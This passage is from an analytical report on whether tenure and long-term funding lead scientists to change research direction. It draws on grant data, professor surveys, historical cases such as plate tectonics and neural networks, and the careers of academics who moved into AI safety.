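Besides retraining, the price covers laboratory equipment, single pieces of which often cost over $100,000, and reflects many scientists' preference for the work they already do. A machine learning professor could keep the same computers, so equipment should add less to the price. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls for topics that scientists have neglected. If the largest sums go to the least attractive topics, money will seem to influence scientists less than it does.

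Myers found that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost to funders.

### Switching early and late in a career

Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, compared the 10 percent most productive scientists with scientists in general. The most productive switched between topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. The pattern remained when Zeng and colleagues left out productive scientists whose work attracted few citations.

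Twelve years after a first paper, many American professors have recently got tenure, but successful scientists also come to lead large groups at about that time, so job security may not be the explanation. A professor with eight students on three subjects will publish on each in turn and seem to switch constantly without giving anything up. Early in a career, cause and effect could also be reversed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some young scientists may switch because their research is not progressing.

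Later studies agree more about early careers than late ones. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) also finds an advantage in specialising, and discusses the possible explanation that specialists can more easily become known in a particular community. That should matter most to researchers who are not yet known. But Lin and colleagues found that generalists published less than specialists even late in their careers. Both results can hold if productive senior scientists move between neighbouring topics but seldom enter new fields, which would also fit what happens to professors' topics around tenure.

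### What job security changes

As a rough calculation, a researcher with an average hit rate of 5 percent might write 12 papers in three years. Based on comparisons between papers by the same person, each paper has a 7.1 percent chance of being a hit if the researcher stays close to their earlier work and a 3.2 percent chance if they move as far from it as possible. Moving that far reduces the expected number of hits from 0.85 to 0.38. If each paper's success is independent of the others, it also reduces the chance of at least one hit from 59 to 32 percent.

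Losing about half a hit paper could decide the tenure case of an assistant professor three years from review, and rejected papers would weaken the case further. A tenured professor with the same loss keeps the job, and the loss seems modest for someone with decades of work ahead. The calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because pivot size shrinks as papers in the new field accumulate, but it also understates the loss by leaving out people who tried a new field and never published in it.

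Yet the scientists in Myers's study behaved as though even a small move had serious drawbacks, so lost citations are probably not the main deterrent. A professor who moves must also persuade grant reviewers without a track record, supervise students halfway through theses on the old subject, and perhaps give up work they enjoy. Tenure helps with none of this, and the value of its protection against dismissal depends on how far the professor has to move.

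A machine learning researcher who moves into safety but still cites the same conferences should face little extra penalty, and so little extra risk of missing tenure, unless the department dislikes the subject. A physicist or philosopher who moved before the tenure decision would risk much more. So if job security affects who enters AI safety, it should matter more for physicists and philosophers than for machine learning researchers.

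## Evidence from research grants and surveys of professors

A tenured professor's salary may be secure for 30 years, but laboratory funding usually comes a few years at a time. Myers and Tham (2023) report in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that the median grant at about 150 of the largest US research universities was $300,000 over three years. If a laboratory depends on such grants, the reviewers of its next application may influence its research direction more than the university that pays the professor does.

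Those reviewers may prefer scientists to continue their existing line of research. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, the economists Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt examined more than 100,000 cycles of the NIH's standard project grant, the R01, between 1980 and 2015. One of their four measures of risk is how far scientists moved away from their earlier work. In their 2025 version, the NIH renewed riskier grants less often on all four measures, and the penalty was larger for novice investigators. The first papers after a change of direction tend to attract fewer citations, so reviewers may partly be reacting to weaker results rather than to the change itself. Either way, even a tenured professor has a reason not to change direction if they will need another grant.

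Funders can cancel grants they have already awarded. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* describes how the Trump administration ordered many existing federal grants cancelled soon after taking office in 2025, although courts later reversed some of the cuts. A tenured professor who loses a grant this way keeps the job but may have to let staff go.

### Protected space

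The sociologists Grit Laudel and Jochen Gläser use *protected space* to mean the time researchers have to follow their own plans without interference and the resources they control during that time. A new line of research needs enough of both. Tenure gives researchers plenty of time, but their resources depend on the country and the university. A German professorial chair has traditionally come with some staff and a budget, whereas an American laboratory scientist usually has to win grants to get these.

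Laudel, Gläser and colleagues compared how scientists in several European countries took up new lines of research with very different requirements. Physicists who wanted to produce Bose–Einstein condensates, a state of matter that forms close to absolute zero, had to build complicated equipment and could work for years without a result. Linguists who began to study large computerised collections of text might need only a permanent post and some free time, but the physicists also needed money that would last longer than an ordinary project grant.

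In *Beyond Breakthrough Research* (2014), Laudel and Gläser studied projects funded by the European Research Council and concluded that ordinary project grants are badly suited to some important research. Their study relies on interviews and a fairly small number of cases. It explains well how a lack of resources can stop a professor with a secure job from changing direction, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

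### Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two kinds of research funding among scientists whose jobs were about equally secure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, selects people rather than projects. At the time, it appointed scientists for five years (later seven), judged their first renewal leniently, and gave anyone it dropped about two years of funding to wind down. An NIH grant pays for a defined project, usually for three to five years, and a scientist with poor results is unlikely to have it renewed. HHMI's terms are much closer to the contract that Manso derived for encouraging exploration.

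Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They chose award winners because HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so a comparison with scientists in general would mostly have measured talent. They gave more weight to award winners whose earlier records suggested that HHMI was likely to appoint them, then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

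Based on the comparison, HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96 percent more papers among the 1 percent most cited. They also had 35 percent more "flops", meaning papers with fewer citations, adjusted for the paper's age, than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The subject keywords on their papers changed more, which suggests that they moved further from their earlier topics.

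HHMI investigators published 35 percent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign that HHMI had not simply picked rising stars, who ought to fail less often. But the investigators also published 39 percent more papers overall, so the share of flops hardly changed, while the share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 40 percent. If quality had risen and risk had stayed the same, the share of flops should have fallen, so the investigators probably did take more risk, though the increase was smaller than the raw count of flops suggests.

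Some selection remains, because HHMI's reviewers could see things that publication records don't show. They may have favoured scientists who already had a promising new line of work, in which case the change of direction would partly explain the appointment rather than result from it. HHMI funding is also larger, longer and less restricted than an NIH grant, as Myers and Tham point out, so it is hard to credit any one feature. The appointment also brings prestige, which could by itself encourage scientists to take up new topics, as it seems to have done for Fields medallists.

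Myers and Tham note that elite scientists like the HHMI investigators and the comparison group probably had tenure or were clearly on the way to it. If so, job security with ordinary grants left scientists closer to their old topics than job security with HHMI money did. The study cannot show whether HHMI money would have had the same effect on scientists who feared for their jobs.

### Hypothetical grants

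Kyle Myers, who had earlier estimated the price of redirecting NIH applicants, and Wei Yang Tham tried to separate the effects of a grant's size and length. They used a survey of 4,175 professors in all major fields, 59 percent of them tenured. Each professor read about an imaginary grant that they could spend on any research project. The survey randomly varied the grant's value from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

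The table gives the choices that Myers and Tham's model predicts for an average grant:

| Change | Tenured | Not tenured |
|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 62% | 63% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 59% | 47% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 34% | 31% |
| Work faster | 30% | 40% |
| Be more accurate or reliable | 16% | 20% |

Tenured professors chose risky projects much more often than their untenured colleagues, but unfamiliar projects only slightly more often. With samples of this size, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about three points. The professors therefore seem to have distinguished risk from a change of direction, which is reasonable because a cancer biologist can try a risky project without leaving cancer biology. The pattern also fits the publication records of economists, who did not clearly branch out more after tenure.

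The grants were randomly assigned but tenure was not, so age or reputation could explain the difference in risk-taking. The untenured group also includes both assistant professors awaiting a tenure decision and teachers and clinicians who will never face one.

On one set of estimates, lengthening a grant from two years to ten makes tenured professors about 7 percentage points more likely to choose riskier projects and untenured professors about 8 points less likely. The statistical evidence is stronger for the difference between the groups than for either change alone. Myers told Nature in 2024 that someone on a one- or two-year contract cares more about performing in the next year or two than about whether a grant lasts five years or ten. In the survey, tenure-track professors were on average about two and a half years from their tenure decision, and professors off the tenure track had contracts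 of about that length.

Myers and Tham's study is the best evidence that job security and long-term funding work better together than separately, at least in encouraging researchers to take risks. They found no clear effect of grant length on researchers' willingness to pursue new directions, and no reliable difference between tenured and untenured professors.

Bigger grants seemed, if anything, to discourage new directions. Going from $100,000 to $2 million made professors about 8 percentage points more likely to enlarge their ongoing projects and about 5 points less likely to choose unfamiliar ones, though the second result is not significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need specialised people who are hard to find, so a large sum is easier to spend on work already under way. The design may also produce some of this pattern,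 because everyone had to pick exactly two changes. A professor who would use $2 million to do more of everything could report only the two that mattered most, so the answers show priorities rather than the total amount of new work.

All these effects are small for grants that funders might realistically offer. In 2015 the NIH began a programme whose awards were about 30 percent longer and 10 to 20 percent smaller than usual, partly so that researchers could take up new directions. Myers and Tham estimate that a change of roughly this size would alter the probability of any of the five choices by about one percentage point. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, who has studied science funding, told Nature that it was unclear whether the small effects reflected the survey's design or scientists' attitude to change. Bergstrom also suggested that the effects might be small because changing one grant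 does little to change a scientist's overall incentives.

### More time or more money

Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. Each professor saw a short grant and a longer one, and named the value at which the two would be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant's worth to a researcher is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the length in years and γ is the weight on money. Two grants are then equally good when

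A₂ = A₁ × (D₁ / D₂)^((1−γ)/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.77. At that value, a professor offered $500,000 over three years should be willing to take about $405,000 over six years instead, which is only 19 percent less money for twice the time. The NIH programme gave 30 percent more time, for which the average professor would accept a cut of about 8 percent, but the NIH cut funding by more than that. This may help explain why some scientists welcomed the stability while others feared that they would have to lay people off.

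Tenured professors would have given up about $56,000 for one more year on a typical grant, compared with $59,000 for assistant professors awaiting a tenure decision and $61,000 for those outside the tenure system. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Tenured professors should have been willing to give up more than the others if they were waiting for a long enough grant to start something new. How easily professors expected to raise money mattered more than tenure. The third who expected to raise the least per hour of effort would have given up about $72,000, compared with $47,000 for the third who expected to raise the most.

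Professors may value a larger grant over a longer one because one grant is rarely their last. Someone who expects to win another in three years doesn't need the current one to last for ten. But moving into a new field makes the next grant doubtful, and the survey did not ask professors to imagine such a move.

### How professors see risk and spend their time

Myers, Tham and colleagues (2026) asked professors how risky their own research was, as part of the wider survey reported in *The national survey of academic researchers*. They found three especially good predictors of the answers, none of which was tenure: how much of their time professors spent raising money, how willing they were to take risks in private life, and whether they aimed to generate hypotheses or to test them.

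The link with fundraising could mean that ambitious projects cost more, or that having to raise money makes research feel risky. Grants paid about 16 percent of the average respondent's earnings, so some professors may call a conventional project risky because part of their own pay depends on it.

An earlier draft, *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), also reports that professors' administrative work often jumps when they get tenure. In the ten years after tenure, extra teaching, administration and other duties account for about 80 percent of the fall in the hours that professors spend on research and fundraising. These findings come from comparing professors at different career stages, not from following the same people over time, but they make it unlikely that shorter working hours are the main reason output falls after tenure in some disciplines. They also mean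 that tenure gives professors less protected time than one might expect from a permanent contract.

### The Fast Grants survey

Fast Grants, a programme that funded COVID-19 research within days, asked its recipients a broader question than Myers and Tham did. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78 percent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without restrictions, and 62 percent said they would work outside their usual field. Only 81 recipients took part.

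The 78 percent in the Fast Grants survey looks like strong evidence that restrictions on grants, more than fear of unemployment, keep scientists in their current research direction. It is also much higher than the third of professors in Myers and Tham's national survey who chose projects less related to their current work. However, Myers and Tham offered one extra grant and left the rest of the professor's funding unchanged, while the Fast Grants question lifted the restrictions on all of it. The Fast Grants question also seems to have described the money as permanent, so some of the 78 percent may have been responding to the security of the funding rather than the freedom to choose how to use it.

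The respondents were also unusual. They had applied for emergency money during a pandemic, which for many of them must already have meant changing topic. Of these respondents, 57 percent said grant applications took up more than a quarter of their time, whereas professors in the national survey expected to spend 9 percent of their time on fundraising. Scientists who spend that much time on applications have more reason than most to resent the grant system, and the people who surveyed them were known critics of it.

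Stated intentions to change direction are easy to doubt because a survey respondent does not have to learn a new literature or tell a doctoral student that the project is over. Most scientists would also like to think of themselves as bold. But in real NIH applications, Myers found that closeness to past work mattered far more than money.

The national survey has some protection against these problems. Professors reported their salaries fairly accurately where Myers and colleagues could check them against public records, but people who report facts honestly may still misjudge what they would do. Random assignment helps more, because if everyone exaggerates their boldness by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out in a comparison of long grants with short ones. It does not cancel out in a comparison of tenured with untenured professors if one group exaggerates more, and tenured professors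 may feel that they *ought* to be taking risks. The 12-point difference between these groups in the choice of risky projects is therefore less trustworthy than the effects of the grants. The Fast Grants figure involves neither kind of comparison, so it is best read as a measure of frustration.

### The threat of dismissal in a laboratory

Ederer and Manso's experiment observed decisions that earned participants real money, instead of asking what they intended to do. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They started with a previous manager's strategy, which made a reasonable profit in the business district, and could adjust it or try other places. The best location was near a school, but they could only learn this by experimenting.

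Some participants got a fixed wage, some got half of their profits from every round, and some got half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. By the final round, about 60 percent of those on the fixed wage were selling at the school, compared with 40 percent of those paid for performance throughout and 80 percent of those paid only for later performance. Even a fixed wage therefore led to more exploration than paying for performance throughout.

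Ederer and Manso also told some participants that poor profits in the first half would end their job early. These participants explored less, though promising them a payment on dismissal partly reversed this. No other study discussed here assigned the threat of dismissal at random, and the result supports the old argument for tenure. But a participant who moved their lemonade stand to the school gave up only a few rounds of profit. Professors seem to be held back by the specialised knowledge they would lose and the grant reviewers they would have to convince, and participants faced neither problem.

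### Security without money, and money without security

The experiment and the national survey suggest that fear of dismissal discourages risk, but that removing it is not enough to make people change subject. The HHMI comparison suggests that scientists with secure jobs move further from their previous topics when their funding is also long-term and free of conditions. Nobody has properly tested the effect of generous long-term funding on researchers without secure jobs. A funder could do so by awarding flexible grants of about seven years by lottery among good applicants, tenured and untenured, and then tracking the applicants' research topics. Until then, the claim that neither tenure nor flexible funding is enough without the other rests mainly on what professors said about risk.

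None of these studies examined AI safety, but the idea of protected space is another reason to expect tenure to matter more in that field to philosophers, who mostly need time, than to machine learning researchers. For a professor who wants to train and test large models, a funding call for AI safety may matter more than a permanent post. The conditions on the money would matter too, because most professors in the national survey expected to use a large unrestricted grant to expand what they were already doing.

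## How established scientists received earlier new fields

Unlike surveys, which record what professors say they would do, earlier upheavals in science show what researchers did when taking up a new idea could still harm their careers. If job security makes people bolder, senior scientists should have been among the first to take up such ideas, while junior scientists waited until it was safe. A popular view of science predicts instead that junior scientists would take them up first and senior scientists later.

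### Planck's remark and Darwin's theory

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Cape, Coast & Islands NPR's *Study* (2019) traces the remark to Planck's frustration with colleagues who resisted quantum mechanics. The sociologist Peter Messeri traces it to an earlier dispute over Planck's doctoral work on the second law of thermodynamics, and notes that the remark describes that dispute poorly. Only about ten years passed between the first rejections and general acceptance, too few for a generation to die out. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument, was fourteen years older.

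In *Planck's Principle*, Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested whether older scientists were slower to accept Darwin's theory of evolution. They tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* came out, to 1869. Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, older scientists took no longer to do so than younger ones. But the small minority who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International's summary that age had no influence is nearly right, but it leaves out this difference.

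Tenure had little bearing on how British naturalists received evolution, since many of them lived on private money or a church income. Accepting evolution also didn't require a botanist to stop studying plants. Changing an opinion is much easier than changing a research programme, and a professor today can agree that AI may be dangerous and keep working on computer vision.

### Plate tectonics before and after acceptance

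Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, suggested that the effect of age depends on how risky a theory is to adopt at the time. Adopting a theory that most experts think is wrong or disreputable can damage a career, so the first adopters should be mid-career and senior scientists, who can better withstand the damage. Once the theory has a large following, the risk mostly disappears, and younger scientists should then move faster because they are less attached to the old view.

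According to earlier work that Messeri reviews, the first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to him. Younger chemists became more likely than older ones to adopt it only after 1785, when the whole field was converting.

In the 1920s geologists attacked Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents so fiercely that it fell into disrepute, and well into the 1960s most earth scientists still believed that the crust does not move sideways. In 1966 and 1967, findings about the sea floor, the earth's magnetism and earthquakes convinced many of them that it does. By the early 1970s the great majority had accepted the new theory, plate tectonics.

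Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who worked on relevant problems in those years to date when each began doing research that assumed the crust moves. Because it tracks research, the study is more useful here than one of stated opinions. Scientists who had switched by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and those who switched in 1964 were 23 years further on. The gap narrowed from 1966 and then reversed.

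Older geologists appear to have been more open to new ideas than younger ones through 1964, and were probably less open from 1968 on. This is the best historical evidence that people with established careers change direction first when doing so is risky. It is weaker evidence about tenure. Few scientists switched before 1966, so a handful of individuals could account for most of the early difference between age groups. Long careers also bring wide experience, and a geologist who has worked on several continents may be better at judging the evidence.

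The gap is also much larger than tenure alone would produce. If careers lasted 35 years, with equal numbers of people at every stage and tenure after seven years, scientists in the field would average 17.5 years of experience. If only tenured scientists adopted the theory, and all of them were equally likely to, adopters would average 21 years. The gap would then be about four years, not 19. The early adopters seem to have been very senior even among tenured scientists. Harry Hess of Princeton, a leading American advocate, was in his mid-fifties when he published his account of how the sea floor spreads. But some of the magnetic evidence that later settled the debate came from Fred Vine, then a doctoral student at Cambridge.

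### Neural networks when they were unfashionable

Students matter more in the history of neural networks. These are computing systems, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from data instead of following a written program. In the 1960s some highly respected AI researchers declared the approach fundamentally flawed, and by the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on it. It became respectable in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade several thousand people were working on it.

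In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) studied who had entered neural network research early. They sent a questionnaire to about 2,000 researchers in the field, in 35 countries, and received 720 replies. They called the quarter who had entered earliest "pioneers". Among the 377 respondents in their university sample, nearly 70 percent of the pioneers had begun working on neural networks as students, compared with about 54 percent of those who came later.

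Rappa and Debackere suggest that students are freer to be adventurous because they have no reputation to protect, they don't yet need to win grants, and everyone expects some of their projects to fail. Professors have more at stake, and although tenure gives them intellectual freedom, it "cannot ward-off the stigma" of pursuing something far outside the mainstream. Prendergast and Stole include the same fear of looking wrong in their model of ageing managers.

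The survey supports this explanation less well than the 70 percent figure suggests. It reached only people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 and 1989. Pioneers who began as students were 24 on average when they started, and those who began later in their careers were 34, so more of the second group would have retired before the survey, as Rappa and Debackere acknowledge. The survey also missed anyone who tried neural networks in the 1970s and gave up. Publication records avoid part of this problem, and they also point to younger researchers as the ones who open new fields. Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022) describes a study in which small interdisciplinary teams of early-career researchers opened up new technical fields and large specialised teams followed.

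The pioneers' reported motives also fit the explanation poorly. Whether they had started as students or as qualified academics, pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the subject's intellectual appeal and less to funding, recognition and the opinions of leading researchers. These differences remained when Rappa and Debackere controlled for age and experience. Pioneers also planned to stay in the field for more than ten years, compared with two to five for the others, although anyone who has already stuck with an unpopular subject for a decade is bound to be persistent. Temperament seems to have mattered more than career stage, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that some scientists enter new fields more readily throughout their lives.

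The survey did not separate tenured from untenured respondents. Only about 30 of the 95 academic pioneers had entered their new field after their final degree, and these had eight years of professional experience on average. In the United States, someone with eight years' experience would be close to a tenure decision, but the average could equally come from a mixture of new postdocs and senior professors.

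The risk-takers were old among the geologists Messeri studied and young among the neural network researchers Rappa and Debackere studied. However, Messeri looked at working scientists, while Rappa and Debackere counted people from the moment they entered the field, often as students. Both results would make sense if willingness to take up a disreputable idea is lowest between the student and senior stages. A student has little to lose and a senior professor can withstand the loss, but an assistant professor three years from tenure review has a career at stake and no secure position. Neither study tested for such a dip, but it would be worth looking for, because job security should make the most difference at that stage.

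Professors with secure jobs may also have helped by letting students take the risk. The pioneers reported about as much encouragement from their supervisors as later entrants did, although the field was then out of favour. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, the study of biomedical papers that Nature News reported, also found that young and experienced scientists work well together when trying out new ideas. A professor who supervises one student on an odd subject takes little away from the group's main programme, and can build on the student's work if the subject takes off.

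Universities may have suited this arrangement better than other employers. *Institutional variations in problem choice and persistence among scientists* (Debackere and Rappa, 1994), a companion study, found that academics showed the pioneers' characteristics more clearly than scientists in industrial or government laboratories. Tenure could be one reason, but so could the fact that companies and government agencies tell their scientists what to work on.

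### Machine learning researchers after 2012

Neural networks went out of fashion again before one called AlexNet transformed image recognition in 2012. Two doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, created it with their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in his sixties who had worked on neural networks for decades. The method, by then known as deep learning, later displaced much of the statistical work that most machine learning researchers had built their careers on.

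In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied how machine learning researchers responded to deep learning. They followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. For each year they measured *persistence*, the similarity of a scientist's new papers to all their earlier ones. They used a language model to convert titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, then compared equal-sized samples of old and new papers to get a score from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. By this measure, a scientist who applied deep learning to a problem they had always worked on would count as having moved.

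Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists who had previously been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. "Successful" here mostly means prolific. In their main model, each extra paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score 3.2 points higher, while moving from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking was associated with an increase of only 1.5 points. The model compares each scientist with the same scientist in other years, and it pools the decade before deep learning took off with the decade after. It therefore shows that people stay closer to their old work after a productive year, which might happen in any period, but not that leading researchers resisted deep learning.

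A better comparison comes from one of their supplementary analyses, which splits the scientists who kept publishing at these conferences after 2012 into a more persistent and a less persistent half. Differences are in standard deviations:

| Before 2013 | More persistent half compared with less persistent half |
|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.45 higher |
| Earlier papers with the same co-authors | 0.31 higher |
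| Citations | 0.12 higher |
| Years since first publication | 0.07 lower |

Prolific scientists with settled teams stayed closer to their old work, but they were hardly more cited and no older than the others. The method may also account for part of the link between output and persistence. With an alternative measure of persistence that does not need equal-sized samples, the link is only about a third as strong as with a version of the original.

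Age therefore does little to explain who adapted. The model of who adapts does not include age, and the data do not record tenure. The scientists had been publishing for more than a decade on average by 2013, so many of those at universities probably had secure posts, but the cohort was not limited to professors. The comparison also leaves out anyone who stopped publishing at the two conferences. Those who left were slightly younger on average, 13 years into their careers compared with 15 for those who stayed. Some may have given up research, and others adapted and published elsewhere.

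The rewards for adapting were mixed and slow to arrive. After 2012, researchers with a persistence score 10 points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences, but their citations were 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. The citation penalty for staying put was almost zero for papers published up to 2015 and had grown to 2.8 points by 2022. An assistant professor who moved in 2013 and came up for tenure in 2016 would have had fewer papers and little extra recognition for them. A tenured colleague could wait for the recognition, which fits Manso's argument for rewarding people late instead of early.

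The size of the eventual reward is less certain than the loss of output. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013. The persistent member of each pair published 0.84 more papers a year on average, but the difference in citations was only about one percentile point and could be due to chance. Papers multiplied by their citation rank also rose with persistence, so a department that cared about a professor's total contribution to these conferences would have favoured persistence.

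Still, moving away from earlier work surprisingly did not lower these researchers' citations, although it did in the much larger data that showed the pivot penalty. The difference is that their whole field was changing direction too. The popularity of their topics accounts for only about a fifth of the citation penalty for persistence, and reviewers' growing taste for deep learning may account for more.

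The first conference devoted to deep learning, ICLR, began in 2013. Only 65 of the 5,359 established scientists submitted a paper that year, but they accounted for two-thirds of all submissions and more than three-quarters of the accepted papers. A new field can therefore get started with about one percent of established scientists, whether or not the group as a whole welcomes it.

### Fields after the death of a star

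Senior scientists can also affect a new direction by keeping others out of it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Such deaths are unlikely to depend on how promising a subfield is, so if different people start publishing there afterwards, the scientist's absence is probably the reason.

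After a star scientist died, papers by their collaborators fell steeply. Papers by scientists who had not worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent on average, and these additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and more likely to come from people new to the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long".

This supports a weak form of Planck's claim. If outsiders had been writing 100 papers a year in a subfield, they would write about 109 after a star's death, a noticeable but modest increase. Outsiders entered only subfields where the remaining scientists were less hostile to outside ideas, presumably because a star's surviving allies can still review papers and grant applications.

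The newcomers were new to the subfield but not necessarily young, and could include tenured professors from neighbouring subjects. Senior researchers who control a subject that others want to enter can hold back a new direction there, but their seniority can also help them enter another subject. Stars' influence comes from reputation, grants and allies, so tenure contributes at most indirectly, by letting them stay on for longer.

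The number of senior researchers who can choose their own subject may matter as much as how open each of them is to new fields. Jappe and Heinze (2016) compared how universities in Germany and the United States followed up major scientific breakthroughs. Universities with growing budgets and a high share of professors among their scientific staff took up the new fields early, while those with stagnant budgets and few professors mostly did so late. A junior researcher in a professor's group usually works on the professor's subject, so a university with more professors has more people who can decide to try something else. But growing budgets also pay for new posts, and some of the early universities may have hired specialists instead of waiting for their existing professors to change subject.

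### How closely these cases resemble AI safety

Each case matches AI safety only in part:

| Case | Similar to AI safety | Different from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Plate tectonics | A long period in which taking the idea seriously could cost a scientist respect | New data settled the main question within about two years |
| Neural networks before the 1980s | A small field whose value leading AI researchers disputed | Researchers could show progress by building systems that performed a task better |
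| Deep learning after 2012 | Many of the same people, conferences and skills | It replaced older methods, so people who ignored it fell behind |
| Life sciences after a star's death | Senior people influence which papers and grants succeed | The subfields already existed and had recognised leaders |

Of the earlier cases, deep learning involved the researchers most similar to those who might move into AI safety, but it is probably the worst guide to their motives. Specialists in older statistical methods had to respond because deep learning was taking over the problems they worked on. AI safety does not make computer vision obsolete, and a vision researcher can ignore it for a whole career without being cited less. Professors therefore need a positive reason to move into safety, like the neural network pioneers who cared more about the subject than about what their colleagues thought of it.

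Plate tectonics is a better guide to timing. If AI safety followed the same course, the first established academics to enter it would have been well past tenure, and later entrants would have been less senior on average as money, jobs and respectability arrived. At the start, the field would have had students and senior professors but few assistant professors. A count of everyone who works on safety now would not show this pattern, because most of them joined after the career risk had fallen. The dates when individual professors moved, and what their colleagues thought of the subject at the time, are more informative.

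Geologists who accepted that continents move could keep their instruments, field sites and students, and some of their old data became more interesting. Machine learning professors who move into AI safety are in a similar position, but physicists are not. Very few of the early adopters in these cases gave up as much as a physicist moving into safety would.

Histories of science also give more attention to theories that were eventually accepted. Nobody has tracked the senior scientists who took up disreputable theories that never gained acceptance, though there must have been many. The early converts to plate tectonics look bold and perceptive because the continents do move. A professor deciding whether to enter a disputed field cannot know whether its ideas will prove correct, and tenure matters most if they do not.

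## Career records of academics who moved into AI safety

AI safety is young enough that many of the academics who moved into it have explained the decision themselves, in blog posts, interviews and staff pages. These accounts give more precise dates for each move than publication counts can, and they show who kept a university post, who took leave and who resigned.

The table lists twelve well-known cases. Full and associate professors at large North American research universities almost always have tenure, so it is inferred from rank for every professor except Daniel Murfet. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* describes the post he left as tenured.

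| Academic | Post at the time | Change of direction | University post afterwards | Reason or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley (tenured) | Founded a safety research centre, 2016 | Kept | AI may pursue aims that people did not intend |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Montreal (tenured) | Moved main programme, from 2023 | Kept | Human-level AI came to seem close |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus, Toronto | Public warnings, from 2023 | Already retired | Digital systems can share knowledge far faster than people |
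| Scott Aaronson | Professor, Texas (tenured) | Added a topic, 2022 | Leave, then returned | Problems he might be able to solve |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor, Toronto (tenured) | Added alignment to work on law and economics | On leave at Johns Hopkins | AI should fit human values |
| David Duvenaud | Associate professor, Toronto (tenured) | Moved main programme, from 2023 | Sabbatical, then returned | People may lose control even of obedient AI |
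| Jacob Tsimerman | Professor, Toronto (tenured) | Moving main programme, 2026 | Apparently on leave | The most important question of our time |
| Daniel Murfet | Professor, Melbourne (tenured) | Added a topic, then left, 2025 | Gave it up | Wanted to do the work full-time |
| Roger Grosse | Assistant professor, Toronto (untenured) | Moved main programme | Kept, alongside a company job | Society must prepare before machines outsmart people |
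| David Krueger | Student | Began in the subject | Became a professor later | Human extinction |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student, Stanford | Began in the subject | Became a professor later | Accidents caused by AI systems |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Began in the subject | Became a professor later | AI has to learn what people want |

### Professors who stayed and redirected their groups

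Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, moved into AI safety early. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates the founding of his Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence to 2016, when most academics still dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in Krueger's words. Like the senior geologists who accepted continental drift early, Russell moved while the idea was disreputable. Of the twelve careers, his best fits the old argument for tenure. But most AI students have read his textbook, so his reputation could have survived an odd choice of subject even without tenure.

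Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, moved seven years later. He described how it happened in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under human control and followed the argument, but changed nothing, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and impressed him more and more over the next month or two. His estimate for human-level AI dropped to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He had spent more than two years on a way of training neural networks that might help close the remaining gap, and he began to think about his 20-month-old grandchild and to wonder whether he should be working on it.

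Bengio later wrote in TIME that he had "completely reoriented" his research towards AI that is safe by design. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (April 2026), Pomeroy and Whiting still introduced him as a professor at Montreal. He kept his job while changing his main research programme, which is the kind of change job security ought to help with most.

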